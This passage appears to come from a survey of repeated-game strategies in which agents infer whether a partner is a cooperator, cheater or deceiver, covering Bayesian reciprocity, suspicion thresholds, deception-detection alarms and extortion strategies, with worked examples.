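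In the simple giving game, Bob may never find out that Alice is an altruist, because a reciprocator and an altruist behave identically while both players give. His belief that she is a reciprocator therefore stays close to two thirds. Varying the costs can distinguish the two types because, at a belief of two thirds, a reciprocator refuses to help when the cost is more than two thirds of the benefit, while an altruist helps whenever the benefit is larger than the cost.

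Bob may also come to see Alice as an altruist because she forgives him. In the last row of the table, Bob has refused and Alice gives anyway. Bob now considers her 92.9% likely to be an altruist and intends to keep rather than give. Alice may be using generous tit-for-tat, which would eventually refuse him in return, but Bob doesn't have that strategy on his list. Someone who tries to end a feud with an early gift can therefore lose Bob's cooperation.

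The utility function could easily be changed so that the agent valued altruists too, but this could weaken a population of reciprocators. Altruists would then do as well as reciprocators and could become more numerous by chance, and selfish players could later invade by exploiting them. *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2011) explains how a similar process undermines populations of tit-for-tat players. An agent that exploits altruists keeps them rare, which protects its population from selfish players.

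### Inferring the partner's move rule

An agent can also use Bayes' rule without inferring its partner's motives. Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring to C or not to C*, assume that the partner cooperates with fixed probability p if the agent cooperated in the last round, and with fixed probability q if the agent defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, always-defect has 0 for both, and always-cooperate has 1 for both. A partner's readiness to cheat is 1 − p, the probability that it defects after the agent has cooperated.

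The agent begins with equal belief in 121 combinations of p and q, spaced 0.1 apart. If c′ is the probability with which it cooperated in the last round, the likelihood of cooperation by a partner with a given p and q is

p·c′ + q·(1 − c′).

The likelihood of defection is 1 minus the likelihood of cooperation. After each update, the agent picks the most probable combination and adopts it as its own rule. This strategy is similar to the modeler, which copies the move it predicts, but is probabilistic. Patra and colleagues call it Bayesian tit-for-tat. They also tested a less cooperative version, which reduces both probabilities of cooperating by a fixed proportion, and a generous version, which reduces both probabilities of defecting.

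A strategy counted as successful if a population using it could keep out a few players using another. When the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost and the chance of another round was 75%, Bayesian tit-for-tat could keep out most partners with p + q above 1, but not those below 1. With longer games or larger benefits, it could also keep out many of the less cooperative partners, including always-defect.

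Patra and colleagues explain the dividing line at p + q = 1 with a rough approximation. While the agent is still learning, it behaves on average as though it cooperated half the time. A partner facing such an agent cooperates at an average rate of (p + q)/2. If cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player r, the partner earns (r − p − q)/2 a round and the agent earns (r(p + q) − 1)/2. The partner earns more than the agent if and only if p + q is below 1, for any r. Bayesian tit-for-tat therefore tends to lose to less cooperative partners and beat more cooperative ones in direct play. To survive in a population, it has to make up for those losses by cooperating with other agents that use the same strategy.

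It doesn't do that very well, because two copies each start at random and then try to learn a fixed rule that the other doesn't have. By the same approximation, they earn only half of what they would by cooperating steadily. The less cooperative version could keep out a wider range of partners when the benefit was only twice the cost, because it exploited them more. That advantage largely disappeared when the benefit was ten times the cost. In long games with high benefits, the generous version did best against partners that reward cooperation and punish defection (a high p and a low q).

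*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) extends the strategy to a resource that players can deplete. In the rich state, the benefit of cooperation is ten times its cost. Any defection leads to a poor state, where the benefit is only twice the cost. The agent infers a separate p and q for each state. In different versions of the game, returning to the rich state requires both players to cooperate, requires at least one to cooperate, or happens automatically.

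When a population started as defectors, cooperation rose further and the resource was in the rich state more of the time if Bayesian tit-for-tat was among the possible newcomers. The gain was small when one cooperator was enough to restore the resource and Bayesian tit-for-tat appeared no more often than each of its rivals. But Patra and colleagues had left out all rivals that play tit-for-tat or always cooperate in the rich state. When they tested Bayesian tit-for-tat separately against each of the 16 rivals with fixed responses, it beat 10 if both players had to cooperate to restore the resource, and 8 or 9 under the other two conditions.

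Unconditional cooperators could invade a population of Bayesian tit-for-tat players, because Bayesian tit-for-tat players occasionally defect on each other and unconditional cooperators never do. Defectors could then invade the unconditional cooperators. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids much of this weakness because it starts out inclined to trust and knows that its partner may be learning too, whereas Bayesian tit-for-tat assumes that even a copy of itself follows a fixed rule.

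### Intention recognition

Han and colleagues took another approach, intention recognition, or inferring others' intentions from their actions. In their model, a partner's intention is a general disposition to cooperate with the agent or to defect against it. The partner's trust in the agent affects this intention, which in turn affects the partner's moves. The agent can observe only the moves in the last M rounds, so it estimates the partner's trust from how often the agent itself cooperated in those rounds.

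The calculation reduces to a simple rule. The agent cooperates when

s·P + Q ≥ 0.

P is the number of times the agent cooperated minus the number of times it defected in the last M rounds, and Q is the same difference for its partner. The weight s is 2h − 1, where h is the agent's estimate of how likely a fully trusting partner is to intend cooperation. When h is 0.5, s is 0, so trust doesn't matter and the agent looks only at its partner's moves. When h is 0.75, s is 0.5.

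Suppose M is 5, s is 0.5 and both players have been cooperating. If the partner defects once, P is still 5 and Q drops to 3, so the total is 5.5 and the agent keeps cooperating. If the partner keeps defecting, the total falls below zero after the fourth defection, and the agent then defects. Against a partner that defects from the beginning, the agent cooperates only once, because no earlier cooperation offsets the first defection. P is then 1 and Q is −1, which gives a total of −0.5.

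After defecting itself, the agent also expects less cooperation from its partner, because it assumes the partner now trusts it less. The Bayesian Reciprocator, by contrast, excuses a partner who defects in retaliation. Still, Han and colleagues found that in populations of unconditional cooperators, defectors, tit-for-tat players, win-stay-lose-shift players and intention recognisers, the population spent more time made up entirely of recognisers than of any other strategy, even with noise. They conclude that the recogniser corrects mistakes better than win-stay-lose-shift and doesn't share its weakness against pure defectors.

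*The Role of Intention Recognition in The Evolution of Cooperative Behavior* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2011) describes a second version of the agent, which has a list of four strategies and recorded games played by each. The agent finds the strategy most likely to have produced its partner's moves, then makes the move that would earn it the most against that strategy. If the partner's strategy isn't on the list, the agent treats it as the closest one that is.

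In test games of 5 to 10 rounds with 5% noise, the agent correctly identified its partner's strategy 82% of the time. It recognised always-defect, the pure cheater, 99.9% of the time, always-cooperate 86%, tit-for-tat 82%, and win-stay-lose-shift only 58%. Most of its errors therefore involved partners that cooperate at least some of the time.

The agent defects deliberately to learn how its partner responds, rather than waiting for an accidental defection to reveal it. It cooperates in the first two rounds, and if its partner cooperates too, it defects in the third. Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift react to this, while an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating. The agent then resumes cooperating with partners that retaliate and defects permanently against those that don't.

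Han and colleagues used payoffs of 2 for exploiting a partner, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Over ten rounds without noise, the agent earns 9 points against a copy of itself and 18 against an unconditional cooperator, which loses 6. Always-defect earns only 2 against the agent. A population of these agents can therefore keep out always-defect in games of more than three rounds, and unconditional cooperators can't spread in it by chance. In the third round, the agent tests an honest partner by exploiting it, so an observer who counted defections after cooperation would find the agent hard to distinguish from a cheater in that round.

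## How much suspicion pays

An agent is rarely certain of its partner's type, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept before it stops cooperating. If it mistakes a cooperator for a cheater (a false alarm), it loses the gains from cooperating with that partner. If it mistakes a cheater for a cooperator (a miss), it loses whatever the cheater takes before it reacts. With the same evidence, an agent can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other, so the best level of suspicion depends on how much it loses from each.

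### What each error costs

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. As before, b, c and w stand for the benefit, the cost and the chance of another round. The agent can try cooperation by playing tit-for-tat, or it can defect in every round. The table shows its expected total payoff.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
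| **Agent tries cooperation** | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| **Agent always defects** | b | 0 |

The cost of a false alarm is the difference between the two entries in the first column, and the cost of a miss is c. Trying cooperation is better when

p[(b − c)/(1 − w) − b] > (1 − p)c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the agent loses 20 − 3 = 17 points from a false alarm and 1 point from a miss. It should therefore try cooperation if p is above 1/18, or about 6%, even if the partner is very probably a cheater. With w = 0.5, it loses only 1 point from a false alarm, the same as from a miss, and the threshold rises to 1/2.

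The same condition can be written as

p(b − c) · w/(1 − w) > c.

Cooperating in the first round lowers the agent's payoff by c, whichever type it faces. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent then gains b − c in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w). The next table gives the lowest p at which cooperation is worth trying, for these payoffs and for those of Stevens and colleagues.

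| Chance of another round (w) | Expected rounds | b = 3, c = 1 | b = 11, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | never worth trying |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12.5% | never worth trying |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.6% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 4.5% |

An agent can therefore risk trusting almost any stranger at the start of a long relationship, but it needs good evidence before trusting someone it will probably meet only once or twice. The Bayesian Reciprocator uses the same threshold, 1/3 for these payoffs, however long the relationship will last.

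The low thresholds depend on the agent no longer cooperating after one loss. If it cooperates with an undetected cheater for up to three rounds, it loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points at w = 0.9, and the threshold rises from 6% to 14%. If it never stops, it loses 10 points and the threshold is 37%.

A miss is also easier for the agent to discover than a false alarm, because the agent sees the partner defect. After a false alarm, the agent defects, a tit-for-tat partner defects in return, and the suspicion appears correct. This happened when the modeler settled into mutual defection with tit-for-tat.

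### How common cheaters are

The agent can't estimate p from a partner's first few moves alone. It also needs the base rate, the share of cheaters among the partners it might meet. Suppose 5% of partners are cheaters who defect 90% of the time, and the other 95% are honest but defect 10% of the time by accident. Out of 1,000 partners, 45 of the 50 cheaters will defect in the first round, and so will 95 of the 950 honest partners. A partner that defects in the first round is therefore a cheater with probability 45/140, or about 32%. If it defects again in the second round, the probability rises to 81%.

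If cheaters defect nine times as often as honest partners, a partner who defects once is 90% likely to be a cheater only if half of all partners are cheaters. An agent that ignored the base rate might conclude 90% whatever the actual proportion of cheaters.

| Share of cheaters | After one defection | After two in a row | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% | 97% |
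| 20% | 69% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

In these figures, each defection counts as separate evidence, so retaliation would distort them. The agent should count only moves that follow its own cooperation.

### When to stop watching and act

An agent that waits for more evidence makes fewer mistakes, but it keeps losing c each round if its partner is a cheater. Statisticians call this kind of problem sequential testing, in which an observer decides after each observation whether to reach a verdict or take another. Abraham Wald developed the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. The observer keeps a running ratio of how likely the evidence is under each of two hypotheses, and stops when the ratio passes an upper or lower limit.

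In the example above, every defection multiplies the odds that the partner is a cheater by nine, and every cooperative move divides them by nine. The agent therefore only has to track the number of defections minus the number of cooperative moves. If it stops when this difference reaches 2 or −2, it will decide after 2.4 rounds on average, and will condemn one honest partner in 82 and clear one cheater in 82.

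Permanently clearing a partner is a bad idea in a repeated game, because a cheater could behave well until the agent stopped checking. The agent sees its partner's moves anyway, so it can keep watching. It can add one to a count for each defection and subtract one for each cooperative move, without letting the count fall below zero, so that a partner can't build up a negative count to offset later defections. The agent acts when the count reaches a limit.

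| Limit | Average time before an honest partner sets off the alarm | Average time before a cheater sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 rounds | 2.3 rounds |
| 3 | 1,020 rounds | 3.6 rounds |

Raising the limit from 2 to 3 gives a cheater a little over one extra round and cuts false alarms by a factor of about nine. Similarly, an agent using the Derived Belief Strategy waits for several violations before it doubts a rule. A limit of 2 also has the same weakness as tit-for-two-tats, since a partner can defect every other round without ever reaching it.

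An agent can use the payoffs to choose its limit. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, cooperation is worth trying until the probability that the partner is a cheater passes 17/18, or 94%. If 5% of partners are cheaters, it takes three defections in a row to pass that threshold. With w = 0.5 the threshold is 50%, and two defections are enough. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because they assume that one more round will show whether the partner is a cheater, and accidents prevent that. But at w = 0.9, even an agent that needed three more rounds to find out would have a threshold of 86%, so it would continue after two defections, when the probability of cheating is 81%.

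### Not knowing whether there will be a next time

The agent also has to estimate w, and it may not know whether it will meet the partner again. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue that this uncertainty can explain why people in experiments often give money to anonymous strangers they will never meet again. In their account, an agent that mistakes a lasting relationship for a single meeting loses much more than one that makes the opposite mistake, so natural selection favours agents that are generous even when a meeting looks like the only one.

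Each simulated population had 500 agents and evolved over 10,000 generations. In each generation, the agents formed random pairs. Some pairs played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and the others played repeatedly. Each agent saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated games, but the ranges for the two kinds of game overlapped, so the number was never conclusive. The agent then played either tit-for-tat or always-defect, and agents with higher payoffs left more offspring.

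In the first set of simulations, agents used Bayes' rule and the true share of single meetings to judge which kind of game they were in. Their probability of cooperating when they believed it was a single meeting evolved from near zero, where standard theory would keep it. In one example, b was three times c, half of the pairs met only once, and an agent that believed it was in a single meeting had a 16% chance of being wrong. Such agents evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and 96% of the time when they lasted ten. With better evidence, when the belief was wrong only 7% of the time, they still cooperated 47% of the time if repeated games averaged ten rounds.

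The earlier condition explains these results. Delton and colleagues derive the same inequality in their appendix, except that p is the probability that the game is repeated and the partner plays tit-for-tat. With b = 3, c = 1 and an average of ten rounds, p must exceed 5.6%. A 7% chance of a repeated game is just enough if the partner is likely to cooperate in one, which may be why cooperation did not rise further.

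In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, and the strength of evidence they needed before believing that a game was repeated could evolve. They became very reluctant to conclude that they would meet a partner only once. With the same payoffs and the weaker evidence, they cooperated in about 60% of single meetings and defected in only 1% of repeated games. Their payoffs rose even though selection had made their beliefs less accurate.

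Delton and colleagues repeated both sets of simulations with a 5% chance of accidental defection. They also replaced tit-for-tat with grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner first defects and then defects forever. Together, these changes work against generosity because one accident ends a profitable relationship. Agents still evolved to be generous, and their generosity fell substantially only when 90% of meetings were one-time encounters.

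### Objections to the case for generosity

Critics have focused on the fact that agents in these simulations could play only two strategies. In a published letter, McNally and Tanner pointed out that the model had no hesitant strategies, which defect first but may cooperate if the game continues, and no forgiving ones, which return to cooperation when the partner stops defecting. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accept that a hesitant alternative might reduce the advantage of cooperating at once, but maintain that selection would still act in the same direction, only less strongly.

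Whether they are right depends on how the partner responds to an opening defection. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, it falls into alternating retaliation with ordinary tit-for-tat and earns about 11 points, compared with 20 for an agent that cooperates from the start. It loses 9 points by hesitating, less than the 17 it would lose by permanent defection, which fits the reply. But tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against a single defection, so suspicious tit-for-tat gets 3 points in the first round and then cooperates for the rest of the game. It earns 21 points, one more than the agent that cooperated at once, so selection would favour hesitation against a partner this forgiving.

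Zefferman (2013) develops this objection in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*. He cites a 1987 result by Boyd and Lorberbaum in which tit-for-two-tats spreads through a population of tit-for-tat players because it does better against a few suspicious tit-for-tat players. The suspicious players then exploit its forgiveness and take over. Two suspicious players never cooperate with each other, so generosity towards strangers disappears. More generally, the folk theorem in game theory implies that a long enough repeated game has many possible equilibria, including ones with little or no cooperation. Zefferman therefore rejects the assumption that repetition alone makes cooperation the best policy.

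Zefferman reran the original model under all 750 combinations of its settings, with and without additional strategies. He kept several features that favour cooperation, including a starting population that cooperates whenever a game seems likely to be repeated. Cooperation in single meetings varied widely with the available strategies and could nearly vanish. He also ran a version in which each agent had ten partners in its lifetime. When each agent had only one partner, a pair that happened to play hundreds of rounds could outscore everyone else combined, so a poor strategy sometimes took over by luck.

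Zefferman's own explanation for human generosity is that people evolved to learn the norms of their society, some of which are more cooperative than others. Experiments on giving haven't settled the matter. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* notes that people give less when they have stronger cues that their choice is private. This fits the idea that people give to guard against losing a useful partner, but someone who follows a norm of generosity might also want to be seen following it.

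Even with these objections, the two errors can be weighed against each other in the same way, but the result depends on the population. A false alarm does a lot of harm when partners respond to suspicion by withdrawing their cooperation, and little when they forgive. If nearly everyone forgives, an agent can start out suspicious at little risk, but as more agents do so, forgiving them becomes less worthwhile.

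### The price of testing a partner

An agent can often learn more about its partner by doing something unexpected than by watching. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) built an agent that models its partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found that exploring the partner's behaviour could significantly improve the agent's performance. Their *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998) refines the method with an agent that assigns probabilities to several possible models of its partner. The agent judges each move by its expected long-term reward and the information it should reveal about the partner. In their experiments, this worked better than other ways of exploring.

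A test also changes how the partner behaves. Suppose the two players have been cooperating with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, and the agent defects once as a test. The table compares the result with continued cooperation, which is worth 20 points.

| Partner | What the agent does after the test | Effect on the agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates unconditionally | Defects for the rest of the game | +10 |
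| Tit-for-tat | Returns to cooperation | −1.7 |
| Grim trigger | Defects for the rest of the game | −17 |

If the partner must be either an unconditional cooperator or tit-for-tat, defecting to test it is worthwhile when an unconditional cooperator is more than about 15% likely. If the alternative is a grim trigger, the agent needs to be 63% sure that its partner is an unconditional cooperator. Han and colleagues' agent defects in the third round to identify its partner's strategy, so it would permanently lose the cooperation of a partner that plays grim trigger.

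An agent that only wants protection from cheaters has no need to test whether a cooperative partner would put up with being cheated, because only an agent willing to exploit that partner gains from finding out. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, note that always defecting is a best response to an unconditional cooperator, so an agent that maximises its own payoff has a motive to look for one.

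Such an agent benefits more from the opposite test, cooperating once during a run of mutual defection. The agent loses 1 point by doing this, but if the partner plays tit-for-tat, it restores cooperation worth an expected 18 points. The test is therefore worthwhile whenever the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above 1/18, the same threshold as for a first meeting. It won't restore cooperation with a partner that plays grim trigger.

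### No method works with every partner

Even an agent that explores skilfully can't be sure of learning to cooperate with a partner that is also learning. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved this for some games that repeat forever in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. In their analysis, Alice knows the payoffs but not her partner Bob's strategy. Her adaptive regret is the difference between her long-run average payoff and what she would have earned by following the best strategy on a fixed list from the start.

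This comparison accounts for how Bob would have reacted to a different strategy. The more common measure of regret assumes that his moves would have been the same whatever Alice did. Under that assumption, Alice would regret every act of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, even with a tit-for-tat partner who cooperated only because she did.

An example shows why some regret is unavoidable. Alice has two actions. She earns 2 points if Bob matches her action, nothing if he picks the other one, and 1 point if he plays safe with a third option. One possible Bob matches Alice's first action until she tries the second, then plays safe forever. Another does the same with the two actions swapped. Whichever action Alice starts with, one of the two Bobs would play safe from then on. She can do no better than toss a coin, which earns her an average of 1.5 points with either Bob. She could have earned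 2 if she had known which one she faced.

Both Bobs hold a grudge, so Loftin and Oliehoek next considered only partners that forgive. They call Bob's strategy open-ended if, whatever has happened before, each strategy on Alice's list eventually yields its usual average payoff once she commits to it for good. They proved that this isn't enough either. The proof uses a game in which both players choose one of N actions and Alice earns 1 point when they match and nothing otherwise. For any learning method that Alice uses, some open-ended Bob leaves her with an average regret of at least

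½[(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where N is at least 3 and δ can be as small as one likes. The bound approaches 1/18 of a point per round when N is 3, and 1/2 when N is very large.

To see why, suppose first that Alice always settles on one action eventually. Bob picks an action she is unlikely to settle on, and plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he matches the action he picked whenever she has just played it. Alice keeps playing her own choice and is right about one time in N, although the action Bob picked would have earned her a point in every round.

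Now suppose that Alice never stops experimenting. Each time she switches to a new action, Bob plays at random until she is likely to have switched again. He would match any action if she stuck with it for long enough, but he keeps lengthening the time required, so she almost never sees him do it. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments to cover learners that may either settle or keep experimenting.

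An agent deciding whether to give up on a partner has a similar problem, although Bob is not a cheater here and matching actions is not a prisoner's dilemma. The partner might return cooperation only if the agent cooperates for longer than it had planned to. This could happen whatever limit the agent sets, but an agent with no limit would be defenceless against a partner that always defects.

The result depends on a very unusual partner. Bob's strategy is designed around Alice's learning method, and he may gain nothing from frustrating her. For learners that may either settle or keep experimenting, a computer may not even be able to carry out the strategy Bob needs. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable method could succeed with every computable, open-ended partner.

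Alice can do better if she knows more about Bob. A method that de Farias and Megiddo published in 2003 guarantees no adaptive regret if she can judge each strategy within some fixed number of rounds, whatever happened earlier. Bob meets this condition if he plays tit-for-tat, because he then responds only to her last move. Some ordinary learning methods fail it, including fictitious play, which chooses the best reply to how often the partner has used each action over the whole game. If Alice plays one action for 1,000 rounds and then changes, Bob needs about 1,000 more rounds to follow her if he uses fictitious play.

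Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, give another guarantee, that their algorithm will probably learn to play close to the best reply if the partner has a limited memory. Bayesian agents instead rely on a list of possible types of partner. But if the partner is also learning, a Bayesian agent has to form beliefs about the partner's beliefs, including the partner's beliefs about the agent's own beliefs, and so on without end.

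Loftin and Oliehoek would prefer to assume that Bob adapts only when he has a reason to. In one version, he chooses the simplest strategy among those that do best given his beliefs about Alice. If he is certain that she will always play the first action, he has no reason to use a grim trigger, since always matching that action is simpler and earns as much. Another version limits how many levels deep he reasons about her reasoning. Either assumption might exclude partners that keep changing what they require of Alice for no benefit to themselves, but Loftin and Oliehoek had not yet found a learning method with guarantees under either one.

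## Noticing that one's own model of the partner has failed

An agent that can't list every kind of partner can still check whether its predictions are accurate. Bob, the Bayesian Reciprocator, kept giving to Alice even though she alternated between gifts and refusals. He used Bayes' rule to find which of his three types fitted her best, but he never checked how well that type predicted her actions.

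Bob could do the missing check with a short calculation. He believes that a reciprocator who receives gifts refuses only by accident, 2.5% of the time. The chance that such a partner would refuse at least four times in eight turns is about 1 in 40,000, and the other two types fit no better. By working this out, he would be examining his own reasoning, which is metacognition in the strict sense. The Derived Belief Strategy does a rougher version of this check when it counts violations of its firm rules.

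A clever partner can get past such a check by choosing moves that fit one of the agent's types.

### Partners that reason more deeply

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with agents that reason to a fixed depth. An agent at depth −1 reacts to events without modelling anyone. An agent at depth 0 assumes its partner is at depth −1 and tries to infer that partner's type. An agent at depth 1 assumes its partner is at depth 0, so it can calculate what the partner believes about it and how each of its moves would change those beliefs.

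An agent at depth 0 can't add a depth-1 partner to its list of types. That partner contains a model of the agent, so the agent would have to represent itself, including the representation it was trying to build. Reasoning one level deeper doesn't solve the problem, because a partner could always be one level deeper than that. The deeper partner, however, can simulate the shallower agent and find out which moves would mislead it.

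### Posing as a random partner

Alon and colleagues tested this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, which must be a multiple of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The receiver is at depth 0 and considers two kinds of sender. A threshold sender wants to keep at least a certain amount for itself, either 0.1 or 0.5. It starts low, then offers more after a rejection and less after an acceptance. A random sender picks each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability and ignores the receiver's replies. The receiver does best by rejecting a threshold sender's offers until they stop improving, but accepting whatever a random sender offers, since rejecting an offer can't influence later ones.

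A sender at depth 1 can exploit this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

The check that would have helped Bob doesn't work here, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any particular list of 12 offers. Each list has a probability of about 1 in 3 trillion, so a list of twelve 0.1s is as likely as one that looks properly mixed. The receiver therefore has to look at other features of the list.

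### Two checks and a threat

Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two such checks. The first compares the sender's behaviour with what is typical of the type of sender the receiver believes it is facing. In the ultimatum game, this depends on how well the list of offers compresses, since a list with many repeats compresses more than a random one. The second compares the receiver's earnings with what it would expect to earn from that type of sender. If either result falls outside the permitted range, the receiver stops relying on its model.

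The two checks catch different kinds of cheating. A sender that repeated an offer of 0.5 would pass the earnings check but fail the repetition check. Varying its offers between 0 and 0.4 might get a sender past the repetition check for a while, but the receiver would earn too little, so the sender would fail the earnings check. A receiver that accepts every offer from a truly random sender should average 0.5 a round, and over 12 rounds its average will fall between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of games.

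Neither check reveals what the sender wants or how the deception works. Alon and colleagues compare the problem to a parasite that enters an ant colony disguised as an ant. The guards may not recognise the parasite, but they can notice that it eats instead of working.

After an alarm, the receiver needs a policy that doesn't depend on the model it has just rejected. In the ultimatum game, it uses grim trigger, rejecting every later offer. This hurts the receiver too, but it works as a threat because a sender that reasons more deeply can simulate the receiver and foresee the rejections.

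In simulations, the sender responded to the threat by varying its offers, while still pretending to be random. It avoided repeating an offer until it had used up those it found acceptable, then deliberately set off the alarm, which ended the exchange. The ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

That ratio measures fairness, so it can improve even when the receiver earns less. Compared with a game without the alarm, some alarm settings hardly reduced the receiver's earnings, while others cut them by more than half. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains only from offers below 0.5. It makes nothing on average if it imitates a random sender accurately, and it was willing to deal with the receiver only when the checks were lenient.

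### A deceiver deceived

The second test was a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the table shows the row player's points. They play one of the two games, chosen at random.

| Row player's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
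| **Game 2, bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which game it is, but the column player doesn't, and neither sees any points until all 12 rounds are over. A row player at depth −1 assumes the column player chooses at random. On that assumption, top averages 2 points in game 1 and bottom averages two thirds of a point, so the row player plays top. In game 2 it plays bottom for the same reason. A column player at depth 0 can infer the game from this choice and pick the column where it loses nothing.

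A row player at depth 1 bluffs by playing bottom in game 1. The column player concludes that this is game 2 and picks left, which gives the row player 4 points. But a column player at depth 2 recognizes the bluff and picks right, so the row player loses 2 points each round. The row player does not consider this type of partner, so it attributes the unexpected choices to chance.

With the alarm, the row player notices that its partner picks right far too often for a column player at depth 0. Only the check on behaviour can help here, because the points are hidden. The row player then switches to the minimax rule, choosing the row whose worst result is least bad. In game 1 that is top, with a worst result of 0 instead of −2. Top is also the honest move, so the alarm protects the row player by making it stop trying to deceive its partner. The column player responds by picking middle, and neither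 gains anything from the other.

### False alarms and adaptation

A receiver can expect 6 units from 12 rounds with a real random sender, but it loses 4 of them if a false alarm goes off after the fourth round. The threat doesn't help either, because a random sender doesn't change its offers in response. Under strict settings, the alarm effectively ended the receiver's dealings with random senders. Checking after every round also makes a false alarm more likely.

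Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, and none was best against every sender. They point out that an oversensitive alarm would make an agent look paranoid without making it reason more deeply about its partner. The alarm also can't distinguish deception from an ordinary error in the agent's model, or from a partner that is more generous than expected. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a graded measure of how well the model fits, so that the agent could respond more mildly to a small mismatch.

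A deceiver can adapt, as the sender in the ultimatum game did. If it knows the settings, it can calculate when the alarm will go off and stay just inside the limits. For example, a sender facing only the earnings range given above could offer 0.33 on average, leaving the receiver with a third of the money. The alarm therefore limits how much a deceiver can take but doesn't force it to reveal its type. The simulations may understate this problem in one respect and overstate it in another, because their deceiver could predict the victim perfectly but the victim never adjusted its settings.

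### Extortion

A partner can also exploit an agent whose predictions are accurate. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player fix a relationship between the two scores, whatever the other does. Some of these strategies are extortionate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extorter can ensure that in the long run

extorter's score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1).

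Each player scores 1 under mutual defection. The extorter's gain above that score is always χ times its partner's, where χ is the extortion factor. For a factor of 3, one suitable rule is to cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the partner, and 0 after mutual defection.

Suppose the partner always cooperates. Each round is then either mutual cooperation or exploitation by the extorter. If x is the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, it settles where

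x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x),

which gives x = 7/11. The partner earns 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 1.91. The extorter averages 3.73, because it also earns 5 points in the other 4/11 of rounds.

No reply gives the partner more than 1.91. Anything that raises the partner's score raises the extorter's by three times as much, so a partner that only maximises its own score will learn to cooperate in every round. In *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, Roemheld (2013) extends the analysis to other games with two players and two moves, and concludes that purely economic maximisers are open to extortion.

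An extorter looks much more cooperative than an outright cheater, since it cooperates in 64% of rounds with a partner that always cooperates, and in 85% of the rounds that follow mutual cooperation. An agent that weighed cooperative moves against defections, as Bob did with gifts and refusals, would keep cooperating. An alarm that detects failed predictions might not help either, because the extorter's next move depends only on the last round. The agent could correctly learn how likely the extorter is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes. The Derived Belief Strategy keeps a rule for each outcome and plans for its own score, so it should learn to give in to the extorter.

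### Why refusal depends on recognition

If the partner refuses to be extorted and defects permanently, its score falls from 1.91 to 1 point a round and the extorter's falls from 3.73 to 1, so the extorter loses three times as much. The partner gains from refusing only if the extorter gives up and offers better terms, as in an ultimatum game. To see that possibility, the partner has to recognise that the other player is extorting it and might respond to pressure, which it can't do just by learning which of its own moves scores highest.

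Tit-for-tat doesn't give in to extortion, even though it can't recognise it. It keeps its long-run score equal to its partner's. If one player's gain over mutual defection must also be three times the other's, both gains have to be zero, so the players end up defecting against each other and get 1 point each. Tit-for-tat avoids being outscored, but it earns less than it would by giving in.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) cites two of them. In a 2014 experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, extortion subdued human players, but they eventually punished it. In a 2016 experiment, Wang and colleagues found that extortion can outperform generosity.

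### Testing a record of moves for extortion

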